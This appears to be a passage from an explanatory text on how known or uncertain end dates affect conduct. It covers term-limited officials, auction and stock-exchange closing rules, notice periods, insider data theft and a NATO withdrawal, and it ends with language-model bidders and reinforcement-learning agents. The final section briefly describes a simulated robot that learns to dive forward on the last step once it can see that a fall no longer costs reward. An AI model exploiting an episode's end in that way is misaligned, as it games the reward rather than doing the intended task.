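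### Mayors who cannot run again

A term limit makes the end date certain and removes the reward of re-election. Suppose a governor values a second term at 100 and hard work raises her chance of winning it from 40% to 70%. Hard work is then worth 30 to her, or nothing if the law bars her from running again.

If a lottery gave an official a second term with a probability of 70%, her end date would be as uncertain as it is with an election, but hard work would still not improve her chances of getting the term.

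In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Ferraz and Finan compared Brazilian mayors in their first term, who could run again, with mayors in their second, who could not. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each to check the municipality's spending of federal money since 2001. Mayors had therefore spent much of the money before they knew that anyone might check. Ferraz and Finan used the audit reports on 270 first-term and 206 second-term mayors to calculate the share of audited money that involved corruption.

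| Type of corruption | First term | Second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigged purchasing | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Diverted funds | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Inflated invoices | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All types | 5.5% | 7.4% |

First-term mayors misused a share of funds about a quarter smaller than second-term mayors did. Controlling for characteristics of the mayor and the municipality widened the gap from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the raw difference came from rigged purchasing. In the town of Itapetinga, officials advertised contracts for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

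Second-term mayors have also won one more election than first-term mayors and had four more years to learn how to steal, so Ferraz and Finan made three further comparisons. They compared towns where the incumbent had barely won re-election with towns where he had barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and who were therefore probably just as capable. Finally, they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had already served as mayor or local legislator. The gap remained in each case, although Ferraz and Finan can't fully rule out that mayors learn corruption on the job.

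The gap in corruption between first-term and second-term mayors almost disappeared where there was a local public prosecutor or local media. A prosecutor can pursue a mayor after he leaves office, so a second-term mayor still risks prosecution even though he cannot seek re-election. In municipalities without local media, the possibility of re-election lowered corruption by 9 percentage points, but the sample included only about 80 such municipalities, so the exact figure is uncertain.

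Ferraz and Finan also counted cases of bad management that voters were unlikely to notice, such as badly stored medicine. They expected the chance of re-election to make little difference to these cases, and that is what they found. This is consistent with mayors responding to what voters can reward or punish. If second-term mayors had simply stopped caring because they were about to leave office, their management should have got worse too.

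First-term mayors were far from sure of staying in office, as only about 40% of mayors have won a second term since Brazil first allowed re-election. Ferraz and Finan mention a rival theory by Campante, Chor and Do, in which politicians who are less sure of staying in office steal more, like the insecure rulers in Olson's argument. In Brazil, however, the possibility of re-election restrained corruption more where elections were competitive. A mayor with a safe seat can steal with little risk of losing it, so insecurity may improve conduct when behaving well helps a politician stay in office.

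### Governors with one term, two terms or no limit

In Brazil, every mayor who could not run again was in his second term. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) uses differences in term limits across American states and over time to separate the effect of being barred from re-election from that of having served longer. Fourteen states replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit between the 1960s and the early 1990s, so some of their first-term governors could run again and others could not.

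The table shows Alt and colleagues' estimates for these states. The middle column compares first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. The last column compares governors in a second and final term with governors in a first and final term. Neither group in the last column could run again, but the second-term governors had more experience and had won re-election.

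| Outcome | Effect of being able to run again | Effect of being in a second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth per year | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not significant) |

Alt and colleagues treat low spending and taxes as good performance because earlier research found that voters punish governors who raise them. People who want more public services may disagree, but faster growth and cheaper borrowing are harder to object to.

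These results explain why the last-period effect among governors once seemed to vanish. The economists Besley and Case had found that governors who could not run again taxed and spent more, but later found that the difference had faded. As states moved to two-term limits, more final-term governors had already won re-election. In the table, being able to run again lowers spending by about as much as being in a second term does. Comparing first-term and second-term governors under a two-term limit would therefore show a difference of less than 1%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the last term does not affect conduct.

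A state might have changed its term limit to keep an unusually good governor. Alt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the governors in office when the limit changed, and most of the effects grew. Longer limits might also attract better candidates. Governors had slightly more previous political experience after the change, but the increase was not significant.

Alt and colleagues also compared states that had a two-term limit throughout with states that had no limit, which is closer to a comparison of fixed end dates with open-ended tenure. States paid 0.12 percentage points more interest on their debt under second-term governors who had to leave than under those who could run again. Taxes were also 3% higher, though this result is only marginally significant. Differences in spending and growth were in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

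Both comparisons involve differences besides uncertainty about the end date. A governor who can run again also answers to voters and can expect more time in office, so a policy that takes six years to produce benefits is worth more to her than to a term-limited one.

### Terms of different length drawn by lottery

In Argentina, chance decided how long some legislators would serve. When the country returned to democracy in 1983, voters filled every seat in the lower house at once. To stagger later elections, a lottery gave some members two-year terms and others four-year terms. In 2001 a similar lottery gave senators terms of two, four or six years. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi used both lotteries to study the effect of term length. (This is a different Dal Bó from the one who ran the experiment with the four-sided die.)

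The lottery should have made members with long and short terms alike, on average, in ability and experience. All knew when their term would end, and all could run again. Dal Bó and Rossi measured effort by such things as attendance, committee work and the number of bills members introduced, and found that members with longer terms worked harder.

Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that members with two-year terms worked less because legislative work takes time to pay off, and a member who may be gone in two years has less reason to begin it. An owner who fears confiscation might not drill for oil for the same reason. In their view, this effect outweighed accountability, which alone would predict that members with two-year terms worked harder, since they had to answer to voters sooner.

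The lottery therefore gives unusually good evidence that the time left affects conduct when the end date is known. Because everyone knew the date, the lottery can't show whether knowing it affects conduct.

### Judges who must retire

The economists Elliott Ash and Bentley MacLeod found that American state supreme courts performed better after their states introduced a mandatory retirement age, which suggests that a known end date does not always make conduct worse. They compared how these courts changed with what happened over the same period in other states. After the change, the courts published more opinions, and later opinions cited them more often.

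The rule also lowered the average age of the court by removing the oldest judges. Ash and MacLeod found that older judges wrote about as many opinions as younger ones, but that other judges cited their opinions less. Performance improved by more than the change in ages could explain, which suggests that having older judges on the court had also lowered their colleagues' performance.

These results are weak evidence of how an individual judge behaves as her retirement approaches. She might put in less effort in her last year, and the court as a whole could still improve because a younger judge replaces her the year after. To detect a last-period effect, researchers would have to compare judges of the same age, say 68, in states where they must retire at 70 and in states where they may stay. Researchers could improve the evidence on executives in the same way, by comparing 64-year-olds at companies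 with and without a mandatory retirement age.

Making judges' tenure depend on elections doesn't always improve their conduct, because voters may want harsher sentences, which are not necessarily more just. Alt and colleagues describe research by Gordon and Huber, who found that judges in competitive partisan elections gave harsher sentences than judges who faced only a yes-or-no vote on staying. Gordon and Huber compared judges at different points in the electoral calendar and traced most of the difference to the incentive to win votes.

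### What each comparison isolates

The table shows which of the three factors differed between the groups in each main comparison.

| Comparison | Certainty of the end | Time left | Effect of conduct on staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected and unprotected executives (Chen and colleagues) | differs for some | differs | differs |
| Early and late in a contract (Cziraki and Groen-Xu) | similar | differs | differs |
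| Executives near 65 and younger ones (Jenter and Lewellen) | differs somewhat | differs | unclear |
| First-term and second-term mayors (Ferraz and Finan) | differs | differs | differs |
| First-term governors who can and cannot run again (Alt and colleagues) | differs | differs | differs |
| Legislators with long and short terms (Dal Bó and Rossi) | same | differs | similar, but voters decide sooner |
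| Courts with and without a retirement age (Ash and MacLeod) | differs | differs | similar, but the judges differ |

No comparison isolates the effect of knowing the end date. The Argentine lottery comes close to isolating the effect of time left. The comparison of first-term governors is the best evidence on the reward of re-election, because it holds time served constant. However, part of the effect it finds could come from the longer future that re-election offers.

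The results also give little support to the idea that certainty about the end date itself worsens conduct. Mayors and governors with known end dates behaved worse, but they had also lost the chance of re-election. Among the Argentine legislators, for whom that chance stayed the same, those with a distant known end date put in more effort than those with a near one. Executives protected against dismissal manipulated their results less than unprotected executives, whose future was less certain. These findings are consistent with people responding to what they can still gain or lose, and they leave room for only a modest separate effect of not knowing the date.

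A field test of the effect of certainty alone would have to resemble Dal Bó's experiment with the die. A government could appoint officials who may not serve again, give half of them terms of exactly four years, and hold an annual lottery in which each of the others has a one-in-four chance of losing the job. The expected term would be four years in both groups, and no official could extend it by behaving well.

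## Auctions and markets that hide or extend their closing time

Auction sites and stock exchanges sometimes change how a sale ends while leaving most other rules alone, which employers and governments seldom do. Their records can therefore isolate the effect of an ending rule better than records of careers can. The conduct they record is late bidding and price manipulation rather than betrayal of a partner, so these cases test whether a known deadline concentrates strategic action, but not whether people cooperate less as an end approaches.

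### Three closing rules

On an auction site such as eBay, a bidder enters the most she is willing to pay, and the site bids for her, raising her bid only as much as needed to keep her in the lead. The highest bidder wins and pays slightly more than the second-highest bid. In principle, she could enter her maximum on the first day and not bid again.

Whether that is wise depends on her rivals. Suppose Ann would pay up to $60 for a lamp and Ben up to $80, but Ben first bids $30 and raises his bid only when someone outbids him.

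An auction with a fixed close ends at an announced time. If Ann bids $60 early, Ben responds and wins the lamp for about $61. If she bids in the last few seconds, which bidders call sniping, he has no time to respond and she gets it for about $31.

When an auction has an extending close, a late bid keeps it open, for example until ten minutes have passed without another bid. Sniping, or bidding just before the close, no longer helps a bidder because rivals always have time to respond.

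With a random close, chance determines when the auction ends. *Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2006) mentions a 1660 sale of two ships, recorded in Samuel Pepys's diary, at which people could bid only while a candle burned. Economists still call such sales candle auctions. If a bidder waits for what she thinks is the last moment, the candle may go out before she bids, so she has a reason to make her full offer as soon as the auction might end.

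### Late bids on eBay and Amazon

Around 2000, eBay auctions closed at a fixed time, while Amazon auctions used a ten-minute extension. Their rules were otherwise similar. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 auctions on each site, half for computers and half for antiques.

On eBay, 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions received a bid in the last five minutes. On Amazon, about 3% of the auctions in each category did, measured from the time the auction would have closed without that bid. In the last minute, 89 of the eBay auctions received bids, compared with only one on Amazon.

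Sniping on eBay was risky. Of the late bidders who answered a survey, 86% said that at least once, an auction had closed before their bid got through. Even so, 91% said they had planned from early on to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. Some antiques experts said they bid late because other bidders would take an early bid from them as a sign that the item was genuine.

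More experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, though the Amazon pattern was less clear. If people bid late only because they procrastinate, experience should have had the same effect on both sites.

But buyers and sellers chose which site to use, and eBay was a much larger market, with about ten times as many computer listings. Some of the difference in late bidding could therefore reflect who used each site.

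### The same comparison in the laboratory

*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) removed these differences by randomly assigning people to auctions with different endings. Two bidders competed for an artificial good worth between $6 and $10 to each of them, and the winner received her value minus the price.

Each auction began with an early stage that lasted until neither player made a new bid. In the late stage that followed, each player could bid once more. With a fixed close, the auction then ended. With an extending close, a late bid that arrived reopened the early stage. Late bids always arrived in one version of the fixed close. In the other version, and with the extending close, each late bid had a one-in-five chance of being lost.

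The last column of the table shows how close the price at the end of the early stage was to the final price.

| Ending | Late bidders, 1st auction | Late bidders, 18th auction | Early price as share of final price, experienced bidders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending | about 40% | about 10% | over 90% |
| Fixed, late bids may get lost | about 40% | 50% | about 70% |
| Fixed, late bids always arrive | about 40% | 80% | under 50% |

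The total number of bids did not differ detectably between the three, so the ending rule mainly affected when people bid.

Ariely and colleagues let some late bids fail to arrive, partly to test whether bidders wait in order to keep prices down together. Suppose two bidders both value an item at $10 and the minimum price is $1. A bidding war raises the price to $10 and leaves the winner with no gain. If both wait until the late stage, each has a 16% chance that only her own bid arrives, which would gain her $9, so waiting is worth $1.44 on average. A known deadline would then help the bidders cooperate at the seller's expense.

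But late bidding was more common when every bid arrived and this motive was absent. Most snipers were probably taking advantage of opponents like Ben, who raise their bids only when outbid.

Sellers earned slightly more under the extending close than under the other rules, and the item went slightly more often to the person who valued it most. Even with the fixed close under which 80% of experienced players bid late, the median price was 99.4% of what the losing bidder was willing to pay. Ariely and colleagues caution against applying these revenue results to real auction sites, which differ in the number of bidders and the risk of losing a late bid.

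Sniping stops working under an extending close because the rival always gets a chance to respond, not because the extension also makes the end time uncertain. Quick responses had a similar effect in the continuous-time games described earlier, where players cooperated until close to a known end.

Language models show the same pattern. Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran eBay-style auctions with language models as the bidders (*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, 2025). The eventual winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed close, but in only 2 of 30 with an extending close. The models may have learned about sniping from their training text, so this is weak evidence that they worked out the incentive for themselves.

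### Experiments with a random close

Füllbrunn and Sadrieh tested random closes with 216 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Three bidders competed in each auction, and each student took part in 16 auctions under one of three rules. Under the first, every auction ended after stage 6. Under the second, it ended after stage 5 or stage 6, with equal probability. Under the third, the candle auction, the chance of closing was 5% after stage 1, 10% after stage 2 and so on, reaching 100% after stage 20. Candle auctions lasted 5.3 stages on average, and a bidder who waited until stage 6 would have missed 56% of them.

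The table shows the median bid of experienced players as a share of what the item was worth to them.

| Ending | First stage that could be the last | Median bid one stage earlier | Median bid in that stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 6 | 40% or less | almost 100% |
| Random, stage 5 or 6 | 5 | 40% or less | 100% |
| Random, from stage 1 | 1 | – | 100% |

Players made their serious bids in the first stage that might be the last. About three quarters of experienced players made their final bid in stage 5 when the auction could end after that stage, compared with fewer than one in ten when it always ended after stage 6.

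If a repeated game must end within a known window, cooperation in theory unravels backward from the latest possible end. In these auctions the earliest possible end mattered most, because a bidder who hasn't made a serious bid by the close will probably lose the item.

Füllbrunn and Sadrieh found no difference between the three rules in the seller's revenue or in how often the item went to the person who valued it most. But *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* reports that the seller does better under a random close than under a fixed one when the item is worth the same to everyone.

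### Closing prices on stock exchanges

Many stock exchanges set the day's final price in a closing auction. Traders submit orders for several minutes, and the exchange then fills all matching orders at one price. The value of many investment funds and financial contracts depends on that price, so a trader may profit from moving it briefly even if she loses money on the shares.

Hong Kong's exchange used a closing auction with a fixed end from May 2008 to March 2009. On 9 March 2009, someone placed an order to sell 4.7 million HSBC shares two seconds before the close. The price fell from HK$37 to HK$33, and the next morning it opened at HK$37.25. The exchange dropped the auction later that month.

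Suen and Wan (2010), in *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions*, studied 39 large companies during the ten months of the auction and in the year on either side. In the five seconds before the exchange recorded the closing price, a given company had an unusual burst of trading on 22% of days under the auction, compared with 12.5% before and 15% after. But unusually large price movements in those five seconds were less common under the auction, occurring on 10% of days compared with 17% before and 14% after.

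The best evidence of manipulation comes from the expiry dates of contracts whose value could depend on the closing price. Under the auction, sniping was 3 percentage points more likely on those dates, from an average of about 12%. Under the other closing procedure, expiry made almost no difference.

Hong Kong had also used the same auction to set opening prices for more than six years, with few signs of manipulation. Suen and Wan think this is because traders had little reason to manipulate the opening price. A fixed deadline may therefore do little harm when there is little to gain from exploiting it.

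Suen and Wan use "random closing" for the procedure in place before and after the auction, in which the exchange took the median of five prices recorded at known times, 15 seconds apart. Because the times were known, this was not a random close in the sense used here. The procedure also kept orders within about 2.4% of the current price, whereas the auction accepted orders up to 89% below it. Their study is therefore evidence about the danger of a fixed close without tight price limits, and can't show how much a random close would help.

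Markets Media reported that Hong Kong later brought back the closing auction with a random close in the last two minutes. According to *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations*, the 2016 redesign also introduced price limits, so any improvement could have come from either change.

*Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) examines three markets that introduced random endings for their opening and closing auctions. After the change, sudden price distortions at the end of the auction became less likely and prices less volatile. On the one exchange with data on individual orders, traders also changed when they placed and cancelled them.

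Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues (2022), in *How should we ring the closing bell?*, examined changes to closing rules on 45 exchanges over 17 years. They found that random closing times improved trading conditions and reduced signs of manipulation, but that the most effective features were limits on price movements and rules that extend the auction if the price is about to move too far. Like Amazon's rule, these extensions give others time to respond. The study treats limits and extensions as one category, so its main comparison doesn't show which helped more.

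### What a random close leaves unchanged

A random close makes manipulation less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the motive. Suppose a trader profits from a low closing price, and the auction can end at any moment in a two-minute window, with every moment equally likely. If she waits until ten seconds before the window ends to place her order, there is only an 8% chance that the auction will still be open. To be sure that her order counts, she has to place it before the window begins, which gives other traders a minute on average to respond.

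Even a small chance of an early close may change when people act. In the model of *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024), a strategic trader always waits until the last moment to join an auction with a fixed closing time. If there is an 8% chance that the auction will close one period early, she joins sooner. The model assumes no other trader acts strategically, so it leaves out how the others might respond.

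Bids can also bunch at the start of the period when an auction might close. In Füllbrunn and Sadrieh's auctions that ended after stage 5 or 6, the number of bids peaked in stage 5 and then dropped sharply. The candle auctions had no such late peak because they could end from the first stage on. To avoid this rush, an organiser would probably have to let the risk of closing begin early and rise gradually.

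A random close also works only if nobody can predict it. Pepys wrote in 1662 that one bidder at a candle sale kept winning because he had noticed that the smoke sinks just as the flame goes out.

These results don't apply directly to relationships between partners. An auctioneer wants serious bids to come early, so a rule that brings them forward is useful. If uncertainty about the end similarly made partners defect earlier, they would lose rounds of cooperation that they might have kept with a known end date.

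## What happens between notice and the end

Employers, landlords and AI developers usually give notice, so even a relationship with an uncertain end tends to finish with a short period in which everyone knows the date.

### A model of notice

Suppose two players have the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each ordinary round, they receive notice with probability 1 − δ. If they do, they play exactly K more rounds and then stop; otherwise, they play another ordinary round.

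Once notice arrives, backward induction applies, and both players defect in all K rounds. Cooperation can still survive in the ordinary rounds before notice, because the players never know during an ordinary round whether it is the last one.

Mutual defection pays 1 point a round, so the notice period brings each player K points whether or not she cooperated before it. The earlier condition for cooperating under grim trigger therefore becomes

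3/(1 − δ) + K ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ) + K.

The K points cancel out, so the threshold for δ is still 0.5, however long the notice period.

Once notice arrives, the players stop cooperating, and each earns 1 point a round instead of 3. Over K rounds of notice, each player loses K × (3 − 1) points, which is 6 points when K is 3. The table shows the expected totals when δ is 0.75.

| Arrangement | Expected rounds | Expected points each |
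| --- | --- | --- |
| The game stops at once, without notice | 4 | 12 |
| Three rounds of notice | 7 | 15 |
| Three more rounds, but nobody tells the players | 7 | 21 |

Giving notice leaves each player 6 points worse off than keeping the date secret, but 3 points better off than stopping at once, because three rounds of mutual defection are still better than no rounds.

The model assumes that notice takes both players by surprise. If a firm always announced its layoffs in December, employees could start to defect in November. An employee who resigns also knows about her notice before anyone else. If she plans to resign on Monday, she has nothing to lose by defecting on Friday, since her partner will defect during the notice period anyway.

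### Choosing separately for the last round

In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, the economists Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tested a game much like this one, with a single round of notice. In the main treatment, 30 pairs at Tilburg University in the Netherlands played one repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other responded. After each round, the chance of another round was 0.6.

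In every round, the first mover made two choices, one in case the game continued and one in case the round was the last. The second mover made four, because in each case she chose a response to cooperation and a response to defection. The computer then revealed whether the round was the last and carried out the matching choices.

| Share who cooperated | Continuing rounds | Last rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
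| First movers | 56% | 19% |
| Second movers | 39% | 11% |
| Both together | 48% | 15% |

With these payoffs, the threshold for δ was 0.61, so 0.6 was just too low. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 11 points at once and risked 7 points in each later round before the last. She could expect 1.5 such rounds, so her expected loss was 10.5 points.

Selfish players who were sure of each other's selfishness would never have cooperated. But Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second mover gains by cooperating until the last round if more than 2.8% of first movers will repay cooperation through the last round.

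Only 6% of second movers returned cooperation throughout the game, including in the last round. Another 33% returned it only while more rounds remained. The most common strategy, at 44%, was always to defect.

The design also shows why cooperation fell in the last round. Of the 33-point drop, about 19 points came from first movers who expected the second mover to defect, and about 14 came from second movers who stopped cooperating even when the first mover had cooperated. Less than 1 point came from second movers reacting to first movers' defections.

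The first movers were right to be pessimistic, because only 21% of second movers would have returned cooperation in the last round. A first mover could therefore expect about 12.5 points from cooperating and 16 from defecting. Reassuring first movers about their partners would have helped only if the partners also had a reason to behave differently.

Participants in the main treatment chose side by side for the case where the round was the last and the case where it wasn't, which may have sharpened the contrast. Two control groups instead learned before each round whether it was the last. Their cooperation fell from about 40% in continuing rounds to 25% in one group and 20% in the other in last rounds, though the differences from the main treatment were not statistically significant.

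These results fit the model's prediction that people can cooperate before notice even if they expect to defect after it. However, every group knew when the last round had come. Without a comparison group that never knew, the experiment can't show whether expecting notice lowered cooperation in the earlier rounds.

### Factories that announce their closure

Several Swedish researchers have reported that work improved after a factory announced its closure, although the model predicts that it will suffer. Bergman and Wigblad (1999), in *Workers' Last Performance*, describe four cases in which productivity rose under an open or latent threat of closure. In their account, managers lost interest in maintaining the established order, and workers took the chance to improve how they did their jobs. Bergman and Wigblad don't attribute the rise to fear or to anything management did.

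Magnus Hansson, a business economist at Örebro University, studied ten closures between 2002 and 2007, eight of them in Sweden. According to *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (Lundegårdh, 2008), he found the same sequence each time. Productivity fell when the company announced the closure, while people were angry and worried, then rose once negotiations were over and everyone knew the terms.

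Hansson contrasts this with partial layoffs, which he says lower productivity because they create uncertainty and conflict. If he is right, knowing the end date improved conduct in these factories. He recommends longer phase-out periods, which would also give employees more time to find other jobs.

Case studies give only limited support for that conclusion. Hansson used the factories' own production figures, but a closing factory may become more productive without anyone behaving better. It no longer needs to train recruits or stop the machines to try out new products, and it can skip maintenance. A company may also decide to close a factory after an unusually bad year, from which output would have recovered anyway. Comparing closing factories with similar ones that stayed open would help rule out such explanations.

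The pattern was also less uniform than the press summary suggests. Hansson's thesis, *On closedowns*, reports that the rise was statistically significant in three of the four cases in one set.

In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence on layoffs in general. Using Swedish administrative records, they compared revenue per worker at firms that had layoffs of similar size but owed their departing workers different lengths of notice. They used the notice lengths implied by the rules on notice and seniority, so that they would not confuse the effect of notice with firms' reasons for giving more or less of it.

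One paper estimates that a worker's productivity falls by about a third once she receives notice. It also cites a study that found lower team productivity during notice periods and another that found absences rose sharply around the time of notification.

A fall of a third is much less than the complete defection in the model, and not all of it is misconduct. Notified workers spend some of their time looking for new jobs, which is one purpose of notice.

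Both sets of findings may be right, because most layoffs leave the firm running, and Hansson also expects those layoffs to lower productivity. But Cederlöf and colleagues had firms to compare, so their result is the better guide to what usually happens after notice, though the closures suggest that productivity does not have to fall.

One reason may be that a closure is not the end of an employee's career. Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011) studied a 29-month closure during which management kept its targets high. They argue that employees gradually detached from the company and adopted career goals they could pursue after it closed, and that getting through the closure became a step toward those goals.

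### Employees who take data with them

Production figures can be good while departing employees are copying files. The CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University collects cases of such theft that have reached American courts. In more than half of 48 cases, the thief took at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving.

Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, fitted a curve to the number of days between the last known theft and the departure in 26 cases with exact dates. By that curve, an employer who reviewed a leaver's final 60 days would catch about 70% of last thefts. Reviewing only the final three weeks would catch slightly more than 30%.

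American employees who resign customarily give two weeks' notice. On the fitted curve, only about a quarter of last thefts fall within the final two weeks, so most of these thieves had probably finished stealing before they gave notice. Cutting off their access on the day they resigned would have been too late to stop them. Computer logs help because staff can use them to check what a departing employee did before giving notice.

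The timing of the last theft is weaker evidence of a last-period effect than it looks. If employees stole files at a steady rate throughout their employment, averaging about one theft every seven weeks, their last thefts would produce the same curve. Many of the real thieves may well have stolen only once, shortly before leaving, but we can't tell from the date of the last theft.

The sample is also small and the curve fits it poorly, though Moore and colleagues think the review period it suggests is, if anything, too long. They included only cases where the employer discovered the theft after the employee had left. Their figures therefore show when thieves steal but not how many departing employees do.

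Some employers end an employee's access as soon as she resigns, or put her on paid leave until her notice runs out. This protects whatever she hasn't already taken, but the employer loses her remaining work and the chance of a proper handover. Moore and colleagues recommend closer review when employers want leavers to stay productive until their last day. They treat immediate removal of access as a separate measure.

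Employers can also pay a worker to leave before her notice period ends. Suppose two more months of notice are worth $3,000 to her, but keeping her would cost the firm $5,000 in lost output. Both are better off if she leaves now with $4,000. If keeping her would cost only $2,000, the firm is better off letting her stay until the end.

In Sweden, collective agreements entitle workers over 55 to longer notice. Cederlöf and colleagues found that workers just above that age received both longer notice and larger severance payments. Some firms seem to prefer paying severance to keeping workers who know they are leaving.

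### An opponent who can wait

In the cases so far, the person who might misbehave is the one whose job is ending. Notice creates a different danger when the departing party is the one that prevents misconduct, because others can wait to misbehave until that party has left.

*Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) studies how NATO handed over security in Afghanistan, using military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks and surveys of about 370,000 residents. Between 2011 and 2014, the Afghan government announced in five stages which districts its own forces would take over. Foreign troops in those districts moved into a supporting role and later closed their bases.

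After a handover began, violence fell compared with districts where foreign troops were still in charge. Incidents with casualties fell by about 0.12 standard deviations. Once the troops had physically left, violence rose by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, for a net increase of about 0.3.

The second result depends on how Fetzer and colleagues accounted for the order of base closures. A simple comparison shows no significant change in violence after a base closed, but commanders may have chosen to leave the calmest districts first, which would hide a rise. They therefore used each district's travel distance to the ten airfields that could handle heavy cargo planes, because troops tended to leave the most remote bases first for logistical reasons, whatever they expected the insurgents to do.

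Fetzer and colleagues think the Taliban were holding back attacks. If attacks are worth more to insurgents after the troops have gone, and attacking now would persuade the troops to stay, the insurgents do better to wait. Waiting also makes the local forces look more capable than they are. The US Department of Defense did take the events of this period as a sign that Afghan forces were performing well.

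Other explanations fit less well. Fewer foreign targets could explain the initial fall in violence but not the later rise. Fetzer and colleagues also looked for signs that Afghan troops had fought better with foreign support, and found none. They can't rule out that the Taliban held back simply to speed up the withdrawal, whatever NATO believed about Taliban strength.

In Afghanistan, conduct improved during the notice period and deteriorated after it, although the last-period effect suggests that conduct should worsen as soon as the end is announced. A quiet notice period is therefore poor evidence that the end will be safe if someone gains by keeping that period quiet.

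Fetzer and colleagues warn that a long public timetable gives opponents the chance to wait. They describe a similar sequence around the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1989 and the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011. But these withdrawals were all announced, so they can't show that a secret one would have gone better. A sudden departure might have brought the same attacks sooner, against local forces with even less time to prepare. Making withdrawal depend on low violence would not solve the problem, because insurgents can meet that condition by waiting.

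### What notice is worth

Notice can be worthwhile even if conduct gets worse. Cederlöf and colleagues found that each additional month of notice raised wages in the next job by 1.7% without delaying its start. Larger severance payments had no effect on wages and kept people out of work longer. Severance pay is therefore an imperfect substitute for notice, apparently because people search more effectively while they still have a job.

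They value the gains from longer notice at 1.2 months of a worker's earnings. After they subtract the lower productivity during notice and the cost of keeping unneeded jobs going, about 0.3 months' earnings remain. Most of the gain goes to the worker, while her current employer bears the loss, so few firms would give long notice unless the law or an agreement required it.

These figures don't include the value of an orderly handover or of treating people fairly. They also leave out rare but large losses, such as the theft of a valuable design. A long notice period for an employee with access to such designs could cost far more than average. The employer can still tell her the date early and reduce her access. Telling her privately, as Salmi suggests for organisations in upheaval, may also limit the effect on her colleagues.

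### Giving people something to lose

A bonus at the end can restore cooperation during notice. Suppose each player in the earlier model receives a bonus after three rounds of notice unless she defected first. She can retaliate against a partner who has already defected without losing her bonus.

| First defects in | Points during notice |
| --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Round 2 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
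| Round 3 | 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 |
| Never | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, plus the bonus |

A player gains most by defecting in the last round, which earns her 2 extra points. Any bonus above 2 points is therefore enough to keep players cooperating in all three rounds, and it prevents each from losing 6 points.

The size of the bonus needed depends on whether retaliation is also penalized. If a player also lost her bonus for retaliating, her partner could defect three times and collect 15 points instead of 9. The bonus would then have to exceed 6 points to deter the partner.

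A bonus paid on the last day can't deter an employee who expects nobody to discover her theft until later. In all 26 of the dated cases that Moore and colleagues analysed, nobody discovered the theft until after the last day. An employer could hold back part of the bonus for a year, but that doesn't help if the theft takes longer to discover.

A good reference works in a similar way, but only if future employers are likely to hear about misconduct. If the chance is one in four, the reference must be worth at least 8 points to offset a gain of 2.

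The Taliban had no bonus or reference to lose. The threat of foreign troops returning might have restrained them after the withdrawal, but the governments that sent the troops had repeatedly called the handover irreversible.

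## How AI models behave when the end is known or uncertain

An AI system can reach the last round of a game, run out of room to finish a task, or be withdrawn by its developer. Most of the evidence concerns games and tasks, although withdrawal is more like a retirement or a factory closure.

Most of the experiments use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A model's only evidence that an end is near comes from its prompt, which is the text it receives, or from the length of the conversation so far. The end of a ten-round game doesn't change the model, which may be playing a thousand other games at the same time and can start another immediately.

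### Time limits in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers usually divide training into episodes and often stop each one after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a simulated robot earns a point for every metre it moves forward, and a fall stops it from earning more. If it can see how many steps remain, it will learn to dive forward on the last one, when a fall no longer matters. If it can't, a dive would usually lose it the points it could still have earned, so it learns to stay upright throughout.

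Pardo and co-authors noted in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that agents without a clock often do fairly well anyway, perhaps because they rarely reach the time limit or because something else they observe is related to the time. Removing the clock therefore doesn't always hide the end. For instance, a robot that always starts from the same spot could tell the time from the distance it has covered.

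Most agents also give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. A constant discount factor acts like a random end. With a factor of 0.99, the agent values future rewards as if the task had a 1% chance of ending at each step, even if it never ends.

If a robot earns 1 point a step and its discount factor is 0.99, an unlimited future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Training that treats a fixed time limit as a real end conflicts with this, because it teaches the robot that the last step is worth only 1. Partial-episode bootstrapping, a method from Pardo and co-authors, adds the robot's own estimate of what would have followed, so the last step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The robot then has no reason to learn special last-moment behaviour. The method makes sense if the limit is only a convenience of training and the real task will go on.

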